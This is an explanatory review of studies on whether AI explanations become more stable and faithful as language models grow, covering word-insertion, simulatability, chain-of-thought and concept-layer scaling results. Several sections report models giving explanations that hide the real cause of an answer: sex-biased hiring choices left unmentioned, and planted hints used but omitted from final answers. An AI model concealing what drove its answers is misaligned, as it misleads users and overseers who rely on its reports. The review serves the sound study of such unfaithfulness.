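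For each text, the researchers should save the model's confidence and every word's score before and after the edit. The gap-and-noise calculation also requires this data. They could then report how often words tie and recalculate the flip rate without the tied cases. They should track each word through the edit, separately count the cases where the edit deleted the top word, and break down the results for each kind of edit by model size.

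The next step is to fit competing curves to each data set. These should include no change with size, a straight line in log size, a power law with and without a floor, and a curve for the odds of a flip. Caballero and colleagues offer a more flexible alternative, the broken power law, whose slope on logarithmic axes changes smoothly at one or more points. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

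where x is the scale and a is the limit. The slope is −c₀ well below the break at d and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it, ignoring the limit, and f sets how gradual the change is. If c₁ is negative and large enough, the curve turns and rises again. Caballero and colleagues think this could matter for interpretability, which they list among the properties that might not improve steadily in larger systems. In their comparison of five formulas, the broken power law gave the best forecasts on 75% of language tasks, while the next best formula won on 10%. It has six constants even with a single break, so a sweep of six sizes could not test it.

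The last step is to forecast the rates for a larger model that was not used in the fit. The researchers should publish each curve's forecast, with an uncertainty range, before measuring that model. A power law would pass if its forecasts were closer to the measured rates than those of the other curves on most data sets, and if its uncertainty range contained them.

Even if the explanation-stability trend passed as a scaling law, that result would hold only up to the largest size tested. Caballero and colleagues trained small models on four-digit addition, where the error starts to fall much faster once the training set reaches about 415 examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data from about the point where the slope changed. Similarly, a sweep of models would not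 reveal a sharp bend in explanation stability beyond its largest model.

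## Whether explanations become more faithful in larger models

The Workday study measured stability, which doesn't show whether larger models' explanations are also more faithful. Nobody can directly observe what drove a model's answer, so researchers test a model's own written explanations by changing the input or the written reasoning and checking whether the model's behaviour matches its explanation. Most tests that edit the input show faithfulness rising with size, at least among small models. The best-known test of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, showed faithfulness falling beyond 13 billion parameters.

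### Inserting a word

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison, covering 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models three kinds of common-sense and sentence-comparison questions and inserted a random adjective or adverb into each. They kept the 5% of insertions that sounded most natural, then recorded whether the model's answer changed and whether its new explanation contained the inserted word.

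Two cases from Qwen 2.5 72B illustrate the test. In the first, a teacher warns her students to behave in a museum, and the model must classify the statement that she is trying to have them enjoy a field trip. It classified this as undecided. When the statement was changed to have the class "exultantly" enjoying the trip, the model switched to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned "exultantly". In the second case, a man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model assigned a probability close to 100% to the text leaving open whether the man was outdoors. When the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model gave a 94% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping, which was also in the original text, and didn't mention "greyish".

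An older version of this test, from 2023, measured how often explanations mentioned inserted words, counting only insertions that changed the answer. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input in every explanation, which doesn't show readers which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues call a test gameable if a model can score well on it even when its mentions of words are statistically unrelated to the words' effects.

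A correlation avoids this. Let I be 1 if the inserted word changed the answer and 0 if not, and let E be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if not. The score is

faithfulness = corr(E, I)

over all insertions. A model that repeats everything always has E = 1, so its mentions can't correlate with anything. An earlier correlation test used the shift in the model's probabilities in place of I. The simpler version accounts for 92% of the variance in that test's scores and also works on models whose developers don't release probabilities.

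The correlation is also flawed because it depends on how often insertions change the model's answer. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the inserted words that change its answer and 20% of those that don't. The correlation is 0.60 if half of all insertions change the answer, but 0.17 if only 1.4% do, the actual share for Qwen 2.5 72B on one data set. When so few insertions change the answer, most of the inserted words a model mentions are irrelevant, and the score favours models that write short explanations.

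F-AUROC removes this dependence. The researchers asked each model for explanations at five settings, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each setting they plotted the share of important words mentioned against the share of unimportant ones, and measured the area under the line joining the outermost points. Mentioning words at random gives an area of 0.5, and mentioning all the important words and no others gives 1. If a model's short explanations mention 50% of the important words and 5% of the others, and its long ones mention 90% and 30%, its score is 0.85.

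Within each family of released models, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. Scores on every version of the test also improved with accuracy on the original questions, and F-AUROC was the most closely associated with accuracy. The researchers did not fit a formula relating scores to model size.

The trend may reflect more sensible decisions in larger models rather than greater self-knowledge. "Exultantly" changes the meaning of a sentence, so a model that interprets the sentence correctly should change its answer, and any sensible explanation will mention the word. "Greyish" should make no difference. As models improve, fewer of their answers should depend on words like "greyish", so plausible explanations will more often be faithful. Siegel and colleagues similarly note that on common-sense tasks, a plausible explanation of an accurate model's answer probably doesn't conflict with a faithful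 one.

### Predicting the model's next answer

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In one task, a model reads a patient's details, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a second patient who differs in at most two details, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of similar inputs from seven real data sets.

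The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, the predictions were right 71.2% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. The explanations closed about 10.3 of the 28.8 points between the original accuracy and 100%, a gain of 36%. For Qwen 3 0.6B, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 69.5%, a gain of 11%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

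| Family | Models | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion | 11%, 16%, 24%, 29%, 34%, 36% |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 18%, 37%, 34%, 35% |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 33%, 34%, 35% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 27%, 34%, 28% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 31%, 28% |

Qwen 3 improves with each increase in size, but the last, from 14 to 32 billion parameters, adds less than two points. All of Gemma 3's improvement comes between 1 and 4 billion. The proprietary models show no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues conclude that size helps only up to a modest level of capability. They also found that the share of explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer fell from 15% to 7% between the smallest and largest Qwen 3 models and from 13% to 6% in Gemma 3.

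Part of the rise could come from larger models answering more consistently, since even a perfect explanation can't fully predict a model that answers partly at random. The team estimated that this randomness capped the gain at 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. They did not estimate the cap for the small models, whose answers may well be less consistent.

The study also tested for self-knowledge by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so they seem to contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack. But the other models' explanations achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so the score mostly measures how well an explanation makes sense of an answer. Because the comparison averages the top three models in each family,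 it can't show whether the advantage grows with size.

Results also varied widely by subject. The average gain was 43% on diabetes diagnosis and only 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. On the dilemmas, every Gemma 3 model's explanations made the predictions worse. In one case, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men.

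### Asking a model to reverse its own answer

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) measured how model size affects faithfulness. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to try to change its own answer, and then classified the edited text. For example, a model that had called a review negative might replace "dull" with "engaging". The paper measures faithfulness as the share of edits that change the model's answer, which it calls the flip rate. A flip is a success here, whereas in the Workday study it counted against the model.

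The study covered ten models from two families, two tasks and three ways of prompting. Averaged over the prompts, the success rates were:

| Family and task | Parameters, in billions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, film reviews | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 4%, 46%, 90%, 89% |
| Llama 3, sentence pairs | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 20%, 23%, 63%, 88% |
| Qwen 2.5, film reviews | 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 12%, 26%, 74%, 80%, 89%, 87% |
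| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 51%, 64%, 84%, 87%, 94%, 94% |

A straight line fitted to all the results rises by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of model size (95% interval 9.2 to 14.7). The line summarizes the whole range fairly, but it can't continue, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Llama 3 8B already reversed 90% of its film-review answers. The 70-billion-parameter version is 3.1 doublings larger, so the line would add 37 points and predict 127%.

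Kalyvas and colleagues also fitted a curve that cannot exceed 100%. On this curve, each doubling of model size doubles the odds of success, so the gain in percentage points depends on the starting rate. A rate of 10% becomes 18%, 50% becomes 67%, and 90% becomes 95%. For Llama 3 70B on film reviews, the curve predicts about 99%, still well above the measured 89%. In three of the four rows, the success rate had stopped rising by the largest model, which suggests a ceiling below 100%. The researchers did not compare several curves or use the fit to predict results for a model it did not include, so the 11.9-point figure describes a trend and is not a predictive scaling law.

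The test also measures skills other than self-knowledge. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would reverse almost any competent classifier's decision, so a model that edits well could succeed without knowing what drives its own decisions. The smallest models may fail because they edit badly or don't follow the instructions. The largest models directed more of their edits at words that people had marked as evidence, but this could also be because they understood the text better. A useful control would be to have each model write edits for another model, as in the swapped explanations above.

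### Mixed and negative results

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, found no trend with model size across 11 open models, most of them with 7, 13 or 40 billion parameters, but they had only 100 examples per task, too few to rule one out. Their own measure calculates each input token's share of the credit for the model's answer and for its explanation, then compares the two sets of shares. A score of 1 means the model used the input in the same way for both, and scores can fall to −1.

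Their figures support few conclusions. The score for explanations written after the answer was higher for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 than for the 7-billion-parameter one on all three tasks in the main results. Between the 7- and 40-billion-parameter chat versions of Falcon, it fell from 0.16 to 0.01 on one task, rose from 0.08 to 0.24 on another and barely changed on the third. The choice of test mattered even more. On one task, between 1% and 65% of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's explanations passed, depending on the test.

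The two researchers argue that such tests measure self-consistency, because they compare one output with another without examining how the model reached its answer. An answer and its explanation could come from separate processes that happen to agree, so self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. The objection also applies to the positive results, which show that larger models' explanations fit their behaviour better but don't establish whether those explanations describe the models' internal processes.

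*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) studied whole concepts instead of single words. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age and personal qualities but never sex.

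To measure faithfulness, the team changed one concept in a question at a time and recorded how far the distribution of the model's answers shifted. They also recorded how often the model's explanations implied that the concept had mattered. The question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across its concepts. On questions about social bias, the team found explanations that hid the influence of bias on the model's answers.

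Mayne and colleagues cite this study as finding that faithfulness falls with size. It is weak evidence about size because it covers only GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which come from two companies that have not published the models' sizes, and the models also differ in training. The nursing example is more useful as a reminder that some questions give a model a reason to leave out the real cause of its answer.

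### Removing the written reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tests whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought at all. The researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is gone, the model may have settled on the answer beforehand and written the reasoning to justify it.

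To study the effect of model size, the team used the simplest version of this test, which compares a model's answers with and without reasoning. The more often the answer changed, the more faithful they considered the reasoning. They tested a series of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On six of the eight, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often, and both smaller and larger models changed theirs less. The decline in measured faithfulness beyond 13 billion parameters is an example of inverse scaling, which also appears in some tests of truthfulness.

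Lanham and colleagues suspected that small models can't make good use of written reasoning, while large models can often answer without it. Results on addition problems supported the second part of this explanation. The share of answers that stayed the same without written reasoning rose with model size on every type of problem, and at any given size it was higher for easier problems.

On easy questions, however, a capable model has to score badly on this test. If its accuracy is a without reasoning and b with reasoning, it must be right both times on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, and on multiple-choice questions this means giving the same answer both times. In the main experiments, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 96% both ways on a set of easy science questions, so at least 92% of its answers had to stay the same, however faithful its reasoning was. On a set of algebra problems,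 it scored 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, so anywhere from 0% to about 85% of its answers could have stayed the same.

Reasoning can also be faithful when the model would give the same answer without it. When asked for 264 + 964, the largest model added the hundreds first, then the remaining 64, and got 1,228. Even if it could have given 1,228 without writing these steps, they might still describe how it adds. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after a decision can be faithful and that they had no independent way to check the model's internal process. Their result is better evidence of how much models need to write their reasoning down than of whether that reasoning is faithful.

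### Correcting for favourite letters

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the test on three families of open models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They suspected that weak models often keep the same answer because they favour a certain letter. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so its reasoning would score as completely unfaithful on the original test.

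Their correction uses two quantities:

U = share of questions answered the same way with and without reasoning

N = share of questions on which the model, without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled

corrected unfaithfulness = U / N

Four imaginary models show what the formula does on questions with four options.

| Model | U | N | U / N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
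| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Knows half the answers and guesses the rest | 62.5% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 25% | 4 |

The correction distinguishes the first model from the last, which the original measure could not do. In the Pythia models, the original measure showed a turning point like Anthropic's, but at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. This pattern became much shallower after the correction, because the high unfaithfulness of the smallest models had come mostly from their tendency to choose certain letters.

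The corrected measure closely tracked accuracy, with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. This result led the researchers to doubt that the measure captures faithfulness at all. But the formula itself produces some of the correlation. When a model can identify the right answer, shuffling usually moves that answer to a different letter, which keeps N low. In the table, U / N rises from 1 to 4 only because the models can identify the right answer more often.

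The reanalysis undermines part of the original finding by showing that letter bias can make small models look unfaithful and that 13 billion parameters is not a general turning point. Bentham and colleagues could not test Anthropic's own models, so they don't know whether letter bias affected the results from those models.

Llama 2 changed its answers less often as it grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and this trend remained after the correction. The table suggests that this is because N is always 25% for a model without a favourite letter, so the correction multiplies every score by four and doesn't change the ranking. Larger Llama 2 models do seem to depend less on written reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether that makes the reasoning unfaithful. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may have encoded the reasoning steps in their parameters and can use them without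 writing them down.

A small study, *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, January 2026), gives another reason for caution about this measure. Mehta applied it to four leading models on 100 school mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem, the answer changed in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. With five attempts, the figure for Claude rose to 89%. More attempts shouldn't change how often a single chain of reasoning affects the answer, so a jump this large probably reflects a fault in the measurement.

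### Reasoning models and planted hints

Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) tested 12 such models from nine families, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another said that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

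The models acknowledged between 40% and 90% of the hints that had changed their answers, and size explained almost none of the difference (R² = 0.07 between faithfulness and the logarithm of active parameters). Size is measured in active parameters because several of the models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 37 billion active parameters, acknowledged 90% of these hints, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with 5.1 billion, acknowledged 85%. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56% and 81%. ByteDance has not disclosed the size of the lowest-scoring model.

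Accuracy predicts faithfulness much better than size does in the same data. Calculated from Young's figures for each model, the R² between accuracy on the original questions and acknowledgement of hints is about 0.47, or about 0.44 without the lowest-scoring model. This fits the association with accuracy in the word-insertion tests. Size may have mattered in those tests mainly because it made models more accurate, but size and accuracy are only loosely connected among reasoning models from nine developers.

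The closest thing to a controlled comparison of size is a pair of models from the research institute AI2, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. With Claude as the judge, acknowledgement rose from 57% in the smaller model to 81% in the larger. With Young's second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, acknowledgement fell from 80% to 72%. Both are reasonable ways of reading the same reasoning, but they disagree about the direction of the trend, so neither establishes it.

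Acknowledgement rates also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints about unauthorised access but only 54% of those about the professor's opinion. The lowest rate, 36%, was for hints that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of hints in Young's study, while Chen, Benton and colleagues found 39% in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the source of Young's six types of hint. Young attributes the higher rate partly to more explicit hints and partly to a more generous judge.

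### Why the studies disagree

The tests measure different things over different ranges of size.

| Test | Parameters | Change with size |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning an inserted word | 0.5–72 billion | Improves within each family |
| Helping others predict answers | 0.6–32 billion, plus proprietary models | Improves, then levels off |
| Reversing its own answer | 1–72 billion | Improves, then mostly levels off |
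| Using the input alike for answer and explanation | Mostly 7–40 billion | No clear trend |
| Changing its answer after reasoning | 0.8–175 billion | Peaks at 13 billion, then worsens |
| Acknowledging a hint | 3–37 billion active | No clear trend |

Siegel and colleagues separate two meanings of faithfulness, a distinction that accounts for the sharpest conflict in the findings. An explanation is faithful in the explanatory sense if it describes how the model reached its decision, and in the causal sense if the decision depended on the written reasoning. As models get larger, their explanations can become more faithful in the explanatory sense and less faithful in the causal sense. For example, a model that can solve an addition problem without written reasoning may describe its method correctly, but deleting the description would not change its answer.

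Much of the remaining disagreement between studies comes from the range of model sizes they tested. In two of the tests that found improvement with size, most of it occurred below about 10 billion parameters. A study that starts at 7 billion would cover only the flat part of such a curve, where differences between developers easily hide any remaining effect of size. A steep slope measured on small models is also weak evidence about the largest ones.

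Easy questions lower a large model's score on tests of whether its answer depends on its written reasoning, if it can answer without that reasoning. But they raise its score on word insertion tests, because a model that understands the question well answers for the same reason that a plausible explanation would give.

The hardest difference to measure is the incentive to hide a reason. Mentioning an inserted adverb carries no penalty for a model, but admitting that it preferred a nurse because of her sex, or copied an answer from a hint, might lower its rating during training if the people or models rating its answers disapprove. In Young's study, a rough keyword search found the hint in about 88% of the models' reasoning but in only 29% of the final answers that users see. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its final answers. The gap may exist because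 short final answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway, rather than because the models are concealing the hint, but users who read only the final answer would often not learn about it.

Siegel and colleagues propose tasks on which a model can reach full accuracy only by using information it has been told to ignore. Running these tasks alongside ordinary questions on several sizes of one model family would show whether explanations still become more faithful with size when a faithful explanation requires the model to admit that it broke an instruction.

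## Training runs that fit scaling laws to interpretability

Most studies of explanations so far compared released models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained their own for *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their employer, Guide Labs, builds language models with an explanatory layer inside. They fitted curves to four measures of how well this layer works in small models, then compared the forecasts with measurements from Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The Workday study of flip rates did not fit a formula or make a forecast. But the Guide Labs measures describe one company's layer, and none of them shows whether an explanation changes when someone edits the input.

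### A layer of labelled concepts

Guide Labs puts a concept layer just before the final linear step, in which a Transformer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The layer rewrites the hidden state h, the list of numbers the network has computed for a position in the text, as

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of directions that represent 33,732 known concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", each with a name and a description. The second part, u, is a similar sum for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model forms during training and nobody has named. The residual, ε, is whatever k and u leave out.

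Because the final step is linear, every token's score is the sum of contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. If the score for "paperback" is 6, these might be 3.5, 1.5 and 1. The known part splits further into one contribution per named concept, and the explanation is a ranking of those contributions.

The three parts always add up exactly to the score because the residual is whatever the named concepts leave over. They would still add up to 6 if random directions replaced the named ones, so the exact sum is little evidence that the explanation is good. The explanation is useful only if the named concepts detect what their names suggest and account for much of the score.

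To train the layer, the company needed text labelled with concepts. Its labelling system, Atlas, collected free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into the library of concepts, and marked which concepts occur in each of about 11 billion passages. Language models named the concepts. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated these names 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted each concept's characteristic words, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

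A good name for a direction can still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" direction that also carries hidden information about gender. The number given for its contribution to a score would be correct, but a reader who saw only the name would misunderstand what information the model had used.

### What the four metrics measure

Concept loss measures how well the layer detects known concepts in new text. The labels apply to whole passages, so the layer combines its probabilities for individual tokens. If it gives a concept probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three tokens, the probability that the concept occurs at least once is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, "present" or "absent", averaged over all 33,732 concepts.

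Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 means little without a baseline. Nearly every concept is absent from any given passage, so the average loss is tiny even for a poor detector. If a passage had ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave each of the 33,732 concepts a probability of 10/33,732 would have a concept loss of about 0.0027. The real number of labels per passage may differ from ten.

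Concept independence loss measures linear overlap between the known part, k, and the unknown part, u. When both carry the same information, the split between them becomes arbitrary. The metric is based on the covariance between k and u, and is zero when they have no linear relation. It does not adjust for the scale of their values, so doubling both would multiply it by 16 without making them any more dependent. Its values may therefore not be strictly comparable across models of different sizes.

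Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that passes through concepts:

(|known part| + |unknown part|) / (|known part| + |unknown part| + |residual part|).

For "paperback", the contribution is 5/6, or 83%. The metric counts unknown concepts as well as named ones, so it can be high even when named concepts explain little of the output. It also ignores signs. If the three parts were 10, −9 and 1, the contribution would be 95%, even though the total score would be only 2 and half of that would come from the residual.

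Known concept alignment measures how well the tokens that a concept's direction promotes fit the concept. For a concept about academic publishers, suitable tokens would include "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback". A separate language model reads the concept's name, its description and the tokens its direction promotes most, then rates the match from 1 to 5.

The training objective includes concept loss, concept independence loss and a term that shrinks the residual, which raises concept contribution. Alignment is the only one of these metrics without a corresponding term. The other three should therefore improve with more training, as ordinary language-model loss does. A scaling law for such a metric can still help a developer plan a model, but it is weaker evidence that models become easier to understand as they grow, because it mainly shows that larger models better satisfy the constraints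 their developers imposed.

### Two formulas and one larger model

Madsen and colleagues ran equal-compute sweeps on two kinds of model with the concept layer. One kind predicts the next token. The other, to which Steerling-8B belongs, is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can work on several at once. For each metric m they first fitted

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β),

where C is compute and e is the value the metric approaches with unlimited compute. The sign is plus for the two losses, which fall towards e, and minus for the other two metrics, which rise towards it. The second formula separates parameters, P, from training tokens, D:

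m(P, D) = e ± (A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β)).

The joint formula is the Chinchilla formula applied to a new quantity. Across both kinds of model and all four metrics, R² was between 0.49 and 0.75 for the compute formula and between 0.62 and 0.94 for the joint one. Models with equal compute differed systematically depending on whether they had more parameters or more text. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that detecting concepts and keeping the two parts separate depended mostly on model size, while alignment depended mostly on data.

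The team then refitted both formulas without Steerling-8B and forecast its metrics:

| Metric | Compute formula: R² | Forecast | Joint formula: R² | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | 0.75 | 2.16 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.50 | 0.915 | 0.88 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 0.64 | 3.87 | 0.93 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

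The compute budgets for the small concept models run only from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31, although the paper describes its experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest of those budgets. That gap makes this a demanding test, and predicting concept contribution to within 0.04 is a real success.

The other forecasts are less impressive. The compute formula's error on concept loss was at most 0.0004, but that could be a fifth of the measured value. On alignment, assuming no change from a smaller model would have worked better than either formula. A 1.5-billion-parameter diffusion model from the team's preliminary tests had already reached about 3.7, only 0.07 below Steerling-8B. The same assumption would have done worse on concept contribution, where the smaller model scored about 0.80.

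Concept independence loss was lower than the compute formula predicted, but two and a half times as high as the joint formula predicted. Guide Labs reports that this metric came out better than predicted, which is true only of the compute formula, although the company presents the joint formula as the finer law. The joint formula fitted the small models better than the compute formula did on all four metrics, but its forecasts were less accurate on two of them.

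### Disagreement about the limits

The two formulas also imply different limits for the same diffusion models. With unlimited compute, alignment approaches 3.92 under the first formula and a perfect 5 under the second. Concept contribution approaches 100% under the first and 86.4% under the second, slightly below what Steerling-8B has already achieved. A developer deciding whether a much larger model is worth building could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same experiments. Madsen and colleagues advise treating several of the fitted limits as bounds, because the curves had not bent enough to locate the limits themselves.

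The exponents differ widely between next-token and diffusion models. For concept loss in the compute formula, β is 0.385 in next-token models and 0.054 in diffusion models. Halving the remaining distance to the limit would take about six times the compute for next-token models and nearly 400,000 times for diffusion models. For alignment, the exponent is smaller in next-token models (0.099) than in diffusion models (0.349). Errors in the fitted limits may account for some of this spread, but the experiments do not support a common exponent.

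Two of the trends were also very weak until the last phase of training, when the team lowered the learning rate to zero, limited how many concepts could be active, and made the layer rely on its own predictions instead of the correct labels. For the diffusion models, the R² of a fitted line rose during this phase from 0.01 to 0.65 for concept loss and from 0.14 to 0.80 for concept independence loss. The laws therefore describe models that have completed this phase.

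### A layer that shrinks relative to the model

The team used the same set of concepts at every model size, so the layer makes up most of a small model but very little of a large one.

| Parameters outside the concept layer | Concept layer's share of the total |
|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% |
| 87 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 26% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% |
| 5.7 billion | 5% |
| Steerling-8B | 4% |

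In the smallest model, 33,732 named directions share 320 dimensions, or about 105 per dimension. In the 5.7-billion-parameter model, they share 3,840 dimensions, or about 9 per dimension. As in the superposition theory, a fixed list of concepts may interfere less in a wider model, and Guide Labs suggests a similar geometric explanation. If so, the improvement depends on the list staying the same length, but the company hopes to expand its library to millions of concepts. Repeating the sweep with a library that grows in proportion to the model's width would show how much of the trend remains.

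The fixed library also complicates the company's claim that the loss penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. Adding the layer made the language-model loss fall slightly faster with compute, with the exponent rising from 0.060 to 0.070 in next-token models and from 0.053 to 0.072 in diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues suspect this steeper slope is misleading, because the smallest models spend most of their parameters on a library they can't use well and so start from an unusually high loss. A Chinchilla-style fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the measured value was 2.72. For diffusion models, these figures are upper estimates of the loss. The team did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the layer, so the layer's effect on loss at that size is unknown.

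Design choices can affect these metrics as much as model size does. In the preliminary tests at 1.5 billion parameters, keeping some correct concept labels in use throughout training raised alignment to about 3.7, while phasing them out left it near 2.6. A more compact way of storing the unknown concepts lowered concept contribution from about 90% to 80%. Removing the residual raised concept contribution to 100% by definition but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. A curve fitted to one layer design may therefore not apply to another.

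### What went wrong in the 8-billion-parameter run

Concept independence loss stayed low for most of Steerling-8B's main training run, on 1.2 trillion tokens, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues traced the rise to two gradual changes in the training method. The share of hidden tokens climbed from 20% to 80%, leaving the model little context, and the layer had to rely increasingly on its own concept predictions. Neither change had caused visible problems in the small tests.

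Two other metrics also worsened as the model trained on more text. Concept loss fell early and then rose slowly, and alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of training before settling at 3.73. This shows that more data does not automatically improve alignment, but it doesn't refute the fitted laws, which describe separate models at the end of training.

The measured values in the forecast comparison come from a stage after the main run, when the team trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with less aggressive masking and a revised penalty for overlap between the parts. Concept independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during this stage. Later training to follow instructions raised it to 2.86, above both forecasts. The small models had gone through neither stage and had learned from a narrower selection of text, so Steerling-8B differed from them in more than size.

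The most telling failure was in controlling the model's output. If a named direction governs whether a model writes about a concept, adding it to the hidden state should push the text towards that concept. In a checkpoint from late in the main run, roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength, a problem the team links to rarer concepts. Where the method worked, it damaged the writing. The average quality score was 0.97 out of 2, compared with 1.59 when the team described the concept in the prompt instead. These failures occurred even though the model had reasonable scores on most of the four metrics. The team later added training for this kind of control, which improved the results.

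Explanation stability would be straightforward to test in these models because the concept layer already ranks the named concepts behind every output. Researchers could measure the flip rate of the top concept at each model size. They could also repeat the training with different random seeds, since the top concept for the same output could still differ between copies even though a fixed library gives every copy the same concept names.

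### Scaling laws for sparse autoencoders

Most language models have no concept layer, so researchers look for concepts after training. The most widely studied tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very long list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

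Training balances two aims, which in Anthropic's version gives the objective

reconstruction error + λ × (total feature activity).

The first term keeps the rewritten state close to the original, and the second keeps most features inactive, so each token has a short explanation. A larger λ gives shorter explanations and less accurate reconstructions.

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried the method on a small four-layer Transformer. They varied the number of features and the length of training to find the best use of a given compute budget. *Circuits Updates* (2024) warned that the link between a low training loss and useful features "may break down at sufficient scale". A month later, Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws to plan autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. At the best settings for each budget, the loss fell approximately as a power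 law in compute.

This law describes the compute needed to train an autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues studied one language model, so their results can't show whether larger language models are easier to explain. They also call the loss "only a proxy" for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. For example, the largest autoencoder had the lowest loss, but 65% of its features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one and 2% in the smallest.

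At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fixed the number of active features directly by keeping only the k strongest for each token. For autoencoders with n features trained on GPT-4, they fitted one formula to both numbers:

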